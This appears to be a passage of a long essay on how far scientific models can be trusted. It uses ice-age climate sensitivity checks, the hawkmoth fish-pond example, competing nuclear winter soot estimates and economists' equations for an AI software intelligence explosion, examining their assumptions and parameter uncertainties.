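Past climates are another source of evidence. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the air held roughly a third less carbon dioxide than it did before industrialisation, and large ice sheets reflected sunlight. Because the warming effect depends on the logarithm of the concentration, losing a third of the carbon dioxide has about 58 per cent of the effect of halving it. The lower carbon dioxide should therefore cool a model with a climate sensitivity of 3 degrees by about 1.8 degrees, and one with a sensitivity of 5 degrees by about 2.9. Strong feedbacks would also magnify the cooling from the ice sheets.

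Several models in CMIP6, a recent generation of climate models, have very high sensitivities. At least one simulated an ice age far colder than geological evidence suggests, which is a reason to suspect that its clouds respond too strongly. Such checks help justify giving some CMIP6 models less weight. The ice age is a valuable test because modellers had mostly tuned their models to the modern climate. The test is still indirect, because clouds may respond differently to cooling than to warming, and scientists have to infer ice-age temperatures from chemical and biological traces.

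Researchers have also looked for *emergent constraints*, which are statistical relationships, across a group of models, between something measurable today and future warming. For example, if the models with the most realistic cloud cover all had high sensitivities, we might conclude that the real sensitivity is high. But some relationships found in one generation of models were much weaker in the next.

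This is less surprising given how many relationships researchers could try. If they compare 100 unrelated features of today's climate with sensitivity, about five will pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. Related models make false discoveries more likely, because a few families of models can look like dozens of separate data points. An emergent constraint deserves more trust when physics explains why the relationship should hold.

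### Can a small error ruin a forecast?

All of this assumes that a model close to the truth will give predictions close to the truth. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this assumption can fail badly. In chaotic systems, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows quickly, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points and counting how often each outcome occurs. This gives good probabilities if the model's equations are right, but Frigg and his colleagues think even a slight error in the equations can make the probabilities worse than useless. They call this the *hawkmoth effect*.

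Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let p = r(1 − r). The modeller thinks that next week's value of r will be 4p. The true law, after some simplification, is 3.92p + 0.32p². The two laws never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week, but the gap grows when we apply them repeatedly. Here is what happens if both start from exactly 0.4:

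| Week | Model | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.877 |

Frigg and colleagues tested probabilities in the same way. They ran 1,024 nearby starting points through both laws, divided the possible values of r into 32 equal ranges, and counted how many points landed in each. The two sets of probabilities looked similar after four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight, so the modeller would have thought the true outcome nearly impossible. They repeated the test from 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. At eight weeks, the model's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half were about as bad as the first example.

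Even the four-week forecasts could lose the modeller money. Suppose the modeller takes bets on which range r will fall in and sets the odds by the model's probabilities. A £1 bet on an outcome that the model gives a 1 per cent chance pays £100 if it wins. If that outcome actually happens 5 per cent of the time, the bet returns £5 on average. In a simulation, nine gamblers who knew nothing about fish each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes within a fixed band of probabilities. Seven multiplied their money at least tenfold.

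The casino stopped losing to these gamblers when it treated every probability below 20 per cent as 20 per cent, so that no bet returned more than five times the stake. Frigg and colleagues suggest that people who rely on imperfect models, such as insurers, might use similarly cautious odds. But the resulting numbers can add up to more than 100 per cent, so they are no longer probabilities, and ordinary decision theory has no rule for using them.

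Applying the fish pond argument to climate requires a reason to expect the same problem in other systems. A system is *structurally stable* if its behaviour changes only slightly when its equations change slightly. Mathematicians have shown that this holds for almost all smooth systems of a certain kind with two variables, but that it can fail for systems with more. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for detailed prediction should have to argue that the model is structurally stable. They admit that they know of no rigorous proof that the probabilities for an unstable system must go wrong as they did for the pond.

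Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that this is an argument by analogy and that most of its claims are overstated. There and in the companion article *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (Goodwin and Winsberg, 2016), they look for differences between the pond and climate models that weaken the analogy. Frigg and Smith later answered that these criticisms fail. The dispute is partly about who has to prove what, since, according to *Climate modelling and structural stability* (2021), the critics question how much the lack of a proof of stability matters for decisions.

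How much a structural error matters depends largely on the quantity being predicted. The pond forecast is meant to place the population within one thirty-second of its range in a particular week. A projection of global warming is an average over the whole planet and several decades, and the conservation of energy limits how far it can stray. In the retrospective test, the global projections of the 1970s still had some value even though they left out the oceans' uptake of heat, which was a serious structural error.

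Frigg and colleagues accept that people are warming the planet, but they criticize projects such as UKCP09, a set of British projections from 2009 that gave probabilities for local conditions up to the 2090s, including the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. The track record of global projections does not test such a figure, which depends on local weather and on closure assumptions whose effects may barely show in the global average. A city planner therefore has good reason to prepare for hotter summers, but much less reason to trust the stated probability of a particular temperature.

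## Nuclear winter

Scientists also use climate models to estimate how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. Burning cities give off smoke that contains soot, particles of black carbon that absorb sunlight. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling usually remove soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, a stable layer that begins about 7 to 20 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can spread around the world and stay for years. *Nuclear winter* is the severe cooling that would follow if enough soot reached the stratosphere.

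According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress, physicists know from first principles how sunlight passes through the atmosphere. The accuracy of a calculation therefore depends entirely on its inputs. The most important inputs are the amount and properties of the soot, and nobody has good data on either for a burning modern city.

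### From a war to a failed harvest

A forecast of nuclear winter has to get through a series of steps, each of which supplies the input to the next.

| Step | What it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| War | Number of weapons, choice of targets | Military judgement |
| Fuel burned | Area of the fires, amount of combustible material, share that burns | Surveys of some buildings, a few wartime firestorms |
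| Soot produced | Type of fuel, supply of air | Many measurements for forests, few for buildings |
| Height reached | Heat of the fire, humidity, wind | Wildfires, a rough estimate for wartime Hamburg |
| Time aloft | Height, composition of the smoke | Volcanic eruptions, wildfire smoke |
| Cooling | Amount of soot and how it absorbs light | Well-tested physics, volcanic eruptions |
| Crop loss | Cooling, rainfall, what farmers and traders do | Very little for sudden cooling |

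The second and third steps come down to a multiplication:

soot = A × F × C × e

Here A is the area burned, F is the *fuel load* (the mass of combustible material per square metre), C is the share of it that burns, and e is the mass of soot from each kilogram burned. A fire with a higher fuel load produces more soot, and it also burns hotter and lifts its smoke higher.

Evidence is also thin for the last step, from cooling to famine. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports an estimate that 5 million tonnes of soot would shorten the growing season by up to 20 days in much of the northern hemisphere. But researchers have mostly studied how crops and ecosystems respond to gradual warming, and the National Academies warn against simply reversing those results to predict the effects of sudden cooling. The number of people who starved would also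 depend on trade and hoarding.

### The 1983 study

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan introduced nuclear winter to a wide public in 1983. They considered a war between the superpowers, and the National Academies list the assumptions behind their main estimate of the smoke:

| Fires | Area (km²) | Fuel load (kg/m²) | Share burned | Smoke per kg burned | Smoke (million tonnes) |
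|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centres | 12,000 | 100 | 100% | 1.1% | 14 |
| Other urban and suburban areas | 230,000 | 30 | 50% | 3.4% | 116 |
| Forest and other wildland | 500,000 | 5 (burned) | – | 3.2% | 80 |
| Long-burning oil and gas | – | 300 million tonnes in total | – | 5% | 15 |

The total is 225 million tonnes of smoke, including about 70 million tonnes of soot. More than half of the smoke came from the second row, so the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel in ordinary neighbourhoods. A later inventory of American residential areas found fuel loads from 7.7 kilograms per square metre in the South to 23.3 in the Northeast. Halving the second row's figure from 30 to 15 kilograms per square metre would remove 58 million tonnes of smoke, about a quarter of the total.

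Turco and his colleagues put the smoke into a model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air. In many of the wars they simulated, average temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. The model had no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to warm the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included both, and the cooling was so much milder that people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". Truthdig's *Nuclear War Would Set Off Climate Catastrophe* recounts that Turco's group repeated its 1983 calculations as the Soviet Union was collapsing and reduced its estimate of the threat.

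Much of this correction came from better modelling of the atmosphere, which scientists could base on established physics. They had no comparable way to correct the estimates of fuel. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 assessment for the US Congress, had already noted that some experts thought American and Soviet cities held too little fuel per square metre for firestorms.

### The Kuwait oil fires

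In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires might rise into the upper atmosphere, dim the Sun over South Asia and damage harvests there. Other scientists expected the effects to stay within the Gulf region.

Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew instruments through the smoke that spring. In parts of the Gulf it absorbed at least three-quarters of the sunlight, but they concluded that the global effects were probably insignificant. The fires gave off fewer particles than expected, about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. The smoke was also less black than expected, stayed fairly low, and did not remain in the air for long. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

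The oil well fires were a weak test of nuclear winter. The wells burned separately for months, and a single burning well gives off far less heat than a burning city, so the smoke was less likely to reach the stratosphere. The wells also emitted only 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, they would have taken about four years to produce the 5 million tonnes that recent studies assume for a war between India and Pakistan.

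They were a better test of how well experts could predict the smoke from an unfamiliar kind of fire. The measurements differed from expectations in several ways, all of which made the global effect smaller. Errors like these multiply, so someone who overestimates each of four factors by 50 per cent will overestimate their product about fivefold.

### What eruptions and wildfires test

Large volcanic eruptions show that particles in the stratosphere cool the ground. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the mass of particles in the stratosphere rose at least tenfold and the world cooled by roughly half a degree. The National Academies report that the amount of particles from a tropical eruption falls to 37 per cent of its initial level in about two years. But volcanic particles are mostly sulphate, which reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding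 air. This should make the smoke rise further and stay up longer, an effect called *self-lofting*.

In 2007, climate modellers predicted that sunlight would lift the smoke of a nuclear war higher into the atmosphere, an effect called self-lofting, according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*. Large wildfires in western Canada let them check this in August 2017. Courthouse News reports that sunlight lifted the wildfire smoke from about 11 to 23 kilometres over two months. This showed that self-lofting happens, but the smoke circled the Earth for around 40 per cent less time than the modellers had calculated. It lasted more than eight months, because highly reactive oxygen molecules broke it down, which they had not expected. The Canadian cloud was too small to have a measurable effect on the climate, and Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating* quotes Yu, one of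 the researchers, as saying that a nuclear war would inject about 10,000 times as much smoke.

The Australian fires of 2019–2020 tested a different step, the share of the smoke that reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee estimated from satellite data that the fires produced 7.5 ± 5 million tonnes of particles, and that 1.1 ± 0.9 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. It put the share at 28 per cent, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points. Dividing one central estimate by the other gives only 15 per cent. The committee's figure is higher because it averaged the ratio over many random draws from the two ranges, and draws with very low total emissions raise that average.

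Some of the Australian smoke rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Simulations reproduced the rise when modellers assumed the smoke was about 2.5 per cent soot and the rest organic matter. Some modellers of nuclear war have assumed pure soot, which would rise faster and last longer. Smoke from burning cities probably contains a share of soot between these two values, but nobody knows how much.

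Eruptions and wildfires together are decent evidence for everything that happens to smoke once it is high in the atmosphere, but not for how a bombed city burns. The main evidence for that is the fires of the Second World War, which varied a great deal. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the fire at Hiroshima. The usual explanations are that Nagasaki had less fuel and more firebreaks, and that hills shielded part of the city from the bomb's heat.

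### The dispute over a regional war

Alan Robock, Toon and their colleagues revived the subject in 2007 by simulating a much smaller war. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, they modelled the use of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, with less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, and found significant cooling and reduced rainfall that lasted for years.

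*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) models a similar war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons and the fires produce 5 million tonnes of soot. In the model, the soot took 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its initial amount, and 20 to 50 per cent of the ozone over populated areas disappeared. Toon's group later estimated that a war of this size would cause 1.25 °C of cooling for several years.

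In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires as well as the climate in the 2007 scenario. They followed the fireball, the spread of the flames and the rise of the smoke, then used a model of the whole Earth. They found only small, brief temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

The two groups hardly disagree about how much soot the fires make. The National Academies give the soot yield that each group assumed, so we can work out how much fuel must have burned in each group's simulation. The last two rows of the table replace both groups' yields with a single yield recommended for burning buildings.

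| Calculation | Fuel burned (million tonnes) | Soot per kg of fuel | Soot (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toon's group, smallest war | 250 | 20 g | 5 |
| Los Alamos, most intense fires | 3.7 | 1,000 g | 3.7 |
| Toon's fuel, yield for buildings | 250 | 7.7 g | 1.9 |
| Los Alamos fuel, yield for buildings | 3.7 | 7.7 g | 0.03 |

Reisner's group assumed the worst case, in which all the carbon in the fuel turns into soot. This almost made up for burning about one-seventieth as much fuel, but the fires still released too little heat to lift most of the smoke beyond the reach of rain. With a realistic soot yield, the Los Alamos fires would have had no detectable effect on the climate. The same correction would cut the soot from Toon's fires by more than half, and if the cooling shrank in proportion, it would fall from 1.25 degrees to about half a degree.

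*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two sides, also traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Wagman and colleagues at Livermore tested this directly in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) by simulating individual smoke plumes and feeding the results into a climate model. When they assumed 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, all of which burned, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5 °C, as ZME Science reports. With 10 kilograms, roughly the Los Alamos assumption, the smoke stayed below the stratosphere, soon cleared and had no global effect.

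Most of the gap therefore comes from fuel load. But the Livermore model did differ from Mills's in how long the cooling would last, because its soot took only two to three years to fall to 37 per cent of its initial amount. If soot takes two and a half years to fall to that level, about 14 per cent remains after five years, compared with 56 per cent if it takes 8.7 years.

### How much fuel is there in a city?

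The two fuel loads fall on either side of an old rule of thumb for when a firestorm can form. A *firestorm* is a fire so intense that it draws in wind from all sides and sends up a single tall column of smoke. Researchers in the 1960s concluded that a firestorm needs at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, along with light winds, an area of more than 1.3 square kilometres and half of the buildings burning at once. The figure of 39 is their estimate for Hiroshima, so it's a weak basis for a threshold. Estimates for Hamburg, where incendiary bombs caused a firestorm in 1943, run from about 146 to 195.

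Toon's group estimated fuel from population, starting from 11 tonnes per person. At that rate, a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre would have 220 kilograms of fuel per square metre. But other researchers examined ten types of land use in Washington, D.C., and found between 3 and 38 tonnes per person. Reisner's group argued that Indian and Pakistani cities are built largely of concrete and would not burn as Hiroshima and Hamburg did.

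A survey of 35 residential buildings in Kanpur, in northern India, in the early 1990s found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor. At that rate, buildings would have to cover all the ground, leaving no streets, and rise more than five storeys to reach the high Livermore figure of 160 kilograms per square metre of ground. That figure therefore seems too high for ordinary Indian housing, though it may suit districts full of shops and warehouses. The low figure looks too low for any densely built district, since two-storey houses covering a third of the ground would hold 20 kilograms for each square metre of the district.

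Robock and his colleagues criticised the Los Alamos study in a published comment, and the Los Alamos group answered in *Reply to comment by Robock et al.* (2019). The group also simulated a city with about 726 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and this time the simulation produced a firestorm, with air moving at nearly 180 metres per second. But only about a tenth of the fuel burned, whereas nearly everything combustible burned in the wartime firestorms, so fuel load can't explain the whole disagreement.

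The length of the simulation may explain some of the difference. The original Los Alamos run covered 40 minutes, and its simulated fires were dying down by the end. In Hamburg, the fires became widespread in the first half hour, peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six hours. If a dense modern city burned like Hamburg, a 40-minute simulation would miss most of the fire.

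### What physics cannot supply

The 2025 review did not settle the dispute, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The review committee ran no simulations of its own. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate system fairly well but understand the fires, ecosystems and social consequences much less well. It also criticised the common assumption that every explosion starts a firestorm, because it thought this unlikely, and asked for surveys of urban fuel and measurements of emissions from burning buildings.

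The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that each country would use about half of its weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed all of them. These are reasonable guesses, but a government could use a different number, or aim at missile silos in open country instead of city centres. The choice of targets might change the smoke estimate more than any improvement in the climate models would. The fuel load also depends on human choices, because people have decided over decades what to build and which materials to use.

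Well-tested physics lets scientists calculate, with some confidence, how much sunlight would be lost if a given mass of soot with known properties reached the stratosphere. In the studies that the National Academies compared, each million tonnes of soot still aloft in the second year reduced the sunlight at the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. But scientists can't use the theory of radiation to work out how much soot a war would put into the stratosphere. A prediction that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by 1.25 degrees is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about targets and fuel.

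Uncertainty usually grows along the chain. The National Academies committee says it always does, but the growth also depends on how strongly each step affects the next. In a very large war, the smoke might block so much sunlight that doubling it would make little further difference, so an error in the fuel load would affect the result less. In a regional war, the same error could determine whether the simulation produces any global cooling at all.

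To find out where the uncertainty comes from, the committee wants different groups to run their models on the same inputs and carry the highest and lowest plausible results from each stage into the next. Agreement among the climate models would not show whether the soot figures were right. The exercise could still help with some decisions. The Livermore results suggest that a war fought away from dense cities would pose much less risk to the climate, and military planners could act on that without knowing how likely any particular war is.

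## AI takeoff modelled with the economics of research

Forecasts of nuclear winter rest partly on well-tested physics, but no part of an AI takeoff model rests on anything so well tested. Most modellers take an equation that economists use to describe how research produces ideas and apply it to research done by machines. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), written by a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, uses this equation to argue that automated AI research could produce years of progress in months.

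### How the equation produces an explosion

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. The equation is

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort goes on duplicated work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a constant research effort improves the software by a constant percentage each year. If β is 1, the same effort adds a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

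While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does all of it, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so with hardware fixed, E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The doubling times then form a shrinking series with a finite sum, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. Modellers usually state this condition in terms of the *returns to research*, r = λ/β, which is the number of times the software doubles in quality when research input doubles. Growth explodes if r is greater than 1.

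*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of the same model, gives Chan, Winter and colleagues' central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. So r is about 1.39, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 0.76, times as long as the last. The table compares this with two other cases, with λ lowered to 1.01 and 0.81. In each case the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

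| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (months) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Total for nine doublings | 17.3 | 40.5 | 75 |
| Total for infinitely many | 19.0 | never | never |

With r at 1.39, software progress is more than ten times as fast after 17 months as at the start. This seems to be the source of the paper's most quoted claim, that a year's progress might eventually take only five weeks, which the Chinese journalist 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. With r at 0.80, AI still does all the research and the software still improves more than 500-fold, but the improvement takes over six years and keeps slowing down.

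The date of the explosion also depends on whether "a 4.5-month doubling" describes how long the first doubling takes or only the initial growth rate. If it describes the initial rate, growth speeds up before the first doubling is complete, and Li and colleagues calculate that A reaches infinity after 16.7 months instead of 19.0. Chan, Winter and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, and they accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

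### An exponent larger than the theory allows

The estimate of 1.40 for λ is above the maximum of 1 in the theory from which the equation comes. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this limit exists because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill, who reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in November 2025, call exponents above 1 unrealistic and blame the data, which are too poor to estimate λ and β separately. The high estimate could also be real, if large teams do achieve more per person.

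Under the equation, if software improves at a steady rate g_A while research effort grows at a steady rate g_E, then β·g_A must equal λ·g_E. Observing the two growth rates therefore gives only the ratio λ/β. Values of 1.40 and 1.01 fit such a record exactly as well as 0.70 and 0.505.

Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio r can be estimated even though the separate exponents can't. The ratio would be enough to determine whether growth explodes in the model, but the date depends on the difference λ − β. If r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 19 months with λ at 1.40, about 26 months with λ at 1 (the theoretical maximum), and 41 months with λ at 0.6. A forecast of 17 or 19 months therefore depends on separate values of λ and β, which the data barely constrain.

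### What economists have tested

The equation comes from *semi-endogenous growth theory*, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. The theory holds that research drives economic growth but ideas become harder to find, so growth lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones wanted to explain why economies grow at a fairly steady rate even though they employ more and more researchers. The best-known evidence for the theory is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research effort had risen steeply in fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine without a matching rise in the rate of progress.

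This is respectable evidence that β is greater than 0 when people do the research, but it doesn't test the equation under the conditions of a takeoff. Ho and Whitfill point out that in the economy as a whole, the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year, while in a software intelligence explosion both would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

At such speeds, factors the equation leaves out could become important. It doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes. But researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which existing software quality limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

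The step from A to E is also untested. In the model, better software provides more AI researchers of the same ability, so Ord thinks it describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research time to become more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether this omission makes the estimated returns too low or too high. If intelligence matters a lot in research, the true returns are higher than the estimates. But if we measure research output by gains in intelligence, progress has plausibly been slower than the efficiency figures suggest, and the returns are lower. Ord's lower bound also assumes that the AI copies can do everything a human researcher does, since a vast number of copies of a weak model would achieve little.

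Researchers have looked for the same kind of feedback in history. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the very long run, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, as we would expect if more people produced more ideas and more ideas supported more people. This is the nearest thing to an observed case of the explosive loop. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth has since slowed. An equation can describe a feedback loop correctly for centuries and still fail once something it leaves out, such as people's decision to have smaller families, begins to matter.

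### Estimates of r

Researchers have estimated r for several areas of AI software by comparing how fast the software improved with how fast the research input grew. 董 reports that Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas. One of the estimates they use has a 90 per cent range of 0.73 to 2.09, which extends well below and above 1.

Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They first measured research input by the number of published papers, and got central estimates above 1 in all three fields, with wide ranges. Paper counts are a poor measure of research input. The count for language models leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a design feature of today's language models that was inspired by work in computer vision. It also doesn't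 directly count the many people who train models.

In their second method they used figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew at a rate of 1.3 a year and staff numbers at 0.85, where these are continuous rates (a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year). They assumed that computing accounts for about 0.67 of the research input and staff for the rest. The efficiency with which language models use training computation grew at about 1.1, or threefold a year. Dividing output by input gives

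r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The middle column of the table below shows what happens if we change only the rate of software progress. The dispute about computing power, discussed after the table, explains the last column.

| Growth of software efficiency per year | r | r with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 times | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 4 times | 1.20 | 0.40 |
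| 5 times | 1.40 | 0.46 |

Whether growth explodes in the model therefore depends on whether software efficiency has been tripling or quadrupling each year, and nobody knows the rate well enough to tell. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was constant, although reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have sped it up. They suspect that counting academic research would raise the estimates of r, because staff and computing have probably grown more slowly in academia than in companies.

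Another mismatch is that the growth figures mostly concern how efficiently developers can *train* an AI model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can *use* one. Treating the two as interchangeable in the takeoff model requires assuming that an AI model trained with twice the effective computing is worth twice as many researchers.

Li and colleagues show how uncertainty about r affects a forecast by using a bell-shaped distribution of log r that matches the range from 0.73 to 2.09 and keeping the other inputs fixed. This distribution gives a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median time until A reaches infinity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The *average* time is infinite even if we are certain that r exceeds 1, because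 values barely above 1 lead to very long waits. At r = 1.01, the wait is about 54 years. Li and colleagues say that their calculation does not validate the range, so these percentages illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast.

### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers need both ideas and computers to run experiments on. The explosive version of the model leaves out the need for computers, because it assumes that research effort can grow as fast as the number of AI researchers while the stock of chips stays the same.

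The mildest way to include computing is to model research effort as K^0.67 · L^0.33, where K is the computing available for experiments and L is the number of researchers. If K is fixed, doubling L raises effort by only about 26 per cent, and growth explodes only if 0.33r > 1. The ratio r = λ/β would therefore have to exceed 3, well above the top of the range that Li and colleagues used. Ho and Whitfill observe that including computing this way cuts all their estimates to a third and puts every central estimate below 1.

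In this formula, extra researchers can always make up for a lack of computing to some extent. If in reality they can't, more AI researchers add nothing once computing runs short, and growth can't explode whatever the value of r. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question by studying how AI companies combine computing and labour. According to Ho and Whitfill's summary, the two looked like good substitutes in one version of the analysis. In a second version, which allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must be about as large as the biggest training runs, they were strong complements, so that each was of little use without the other. Both versions used the same data, so the results differed because of the assumption about how large a useful experiment must be.

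Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, accepts that such bottlenecks would slow progress but argues that AI could plausibly work around them. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the same chips could run more experiments over time. If the computing needed for each experiment falls in proportion to 1/A, the effective supply of computing in the formula above is K·A, research effort is again proportional to A, and the original condition r > 1 returns. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but not if researchers have to test each idea in a run that occupies most of the company's chips, because the company can't do many of those at once however efficient its software is. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how reliably an improvement found in a small experiment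 carries over to a large one, which people can study now.

Hardware can improve too. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues let progress in one field of research speed up the others and let a richer economy pay for more research. Growth explodes in their model if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads quickly enough. Automating 5 per cent of other work is easier to imagine than r exceeding 3, so this may be a more plausible route to an explosion than software alone, though a slower one. The result also depends on estimates of feedback between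 sectors, which is no easier to measure than r.

Two earlier models also cover more of the economy. Davidson's 2023 model starts from an estimate of how much computing it would take to train an AI that could do all the cognitive work people do. It then simulates the years in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including research on chips and software, while investors spend more on AI. Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, connects a similar account of automation to a model of the whole economy in which investment responds to the returns expected from AI. Both models can represent gradual automation, which the simple equation leaves out. But nobody can measure how much computing it takes to automate all cognitive work until that has happened, and running either model with a range of guesses explores parameter uncertainty without testing the equations.

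### Different equations with the same beginning

Suppose we knew the growth of A and the effort behind it perfectly for the first few months of full automation. Ord argues that we still couldn't tell whether growth was heading for infinity. In the standard model, the growth rate is proportional to a power of A. Economists chose this form because it is simple and flexible, and it has the side effect that any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. With other forms this need not happen. If

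dA/dt = kA · log A

then log A grows exponentially. A outruns every exponential curve, yet it is finite on every date. Ord thinks that growth could take this form if, for example, each researcher became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because ideas spread between them only weakly.

He also draws attention to the *generation time*, the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. In the standard equation this time is zero, because any improvement in software instantly speeds up research. In practice, a round takes anywhere from seconds, for changes to the tools around a model, to months for a new training run and decades for a new method of making chips. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't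 reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvements are.

Growth can explode to infinity only if the rounds of improvement get shorter fast enough. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds without limit. Li and colleagues prove that in their version of the model, any fixed delay before new software joins the research effort rules out infinite growth for every value of r. Their proof doesn't cover a system in which some other improvements take effect immediately.

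The table compares three equations with the same initial growth rate and, apart from the delay, the same values of λ and β. The first is the standard model with r at 1.39. In the second, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A, and I have matched how strongly it responds to A at the start. The third adds a three-month delay to the standard model, and I assume the software did not change during the three months before the start. The figures show how many times better the software has become.

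| Months since the start | Standard model | Logarithm | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 380 | 42 | 7.8 |
| 24 | infinite since month 16.7 | 3,900 | 52 |

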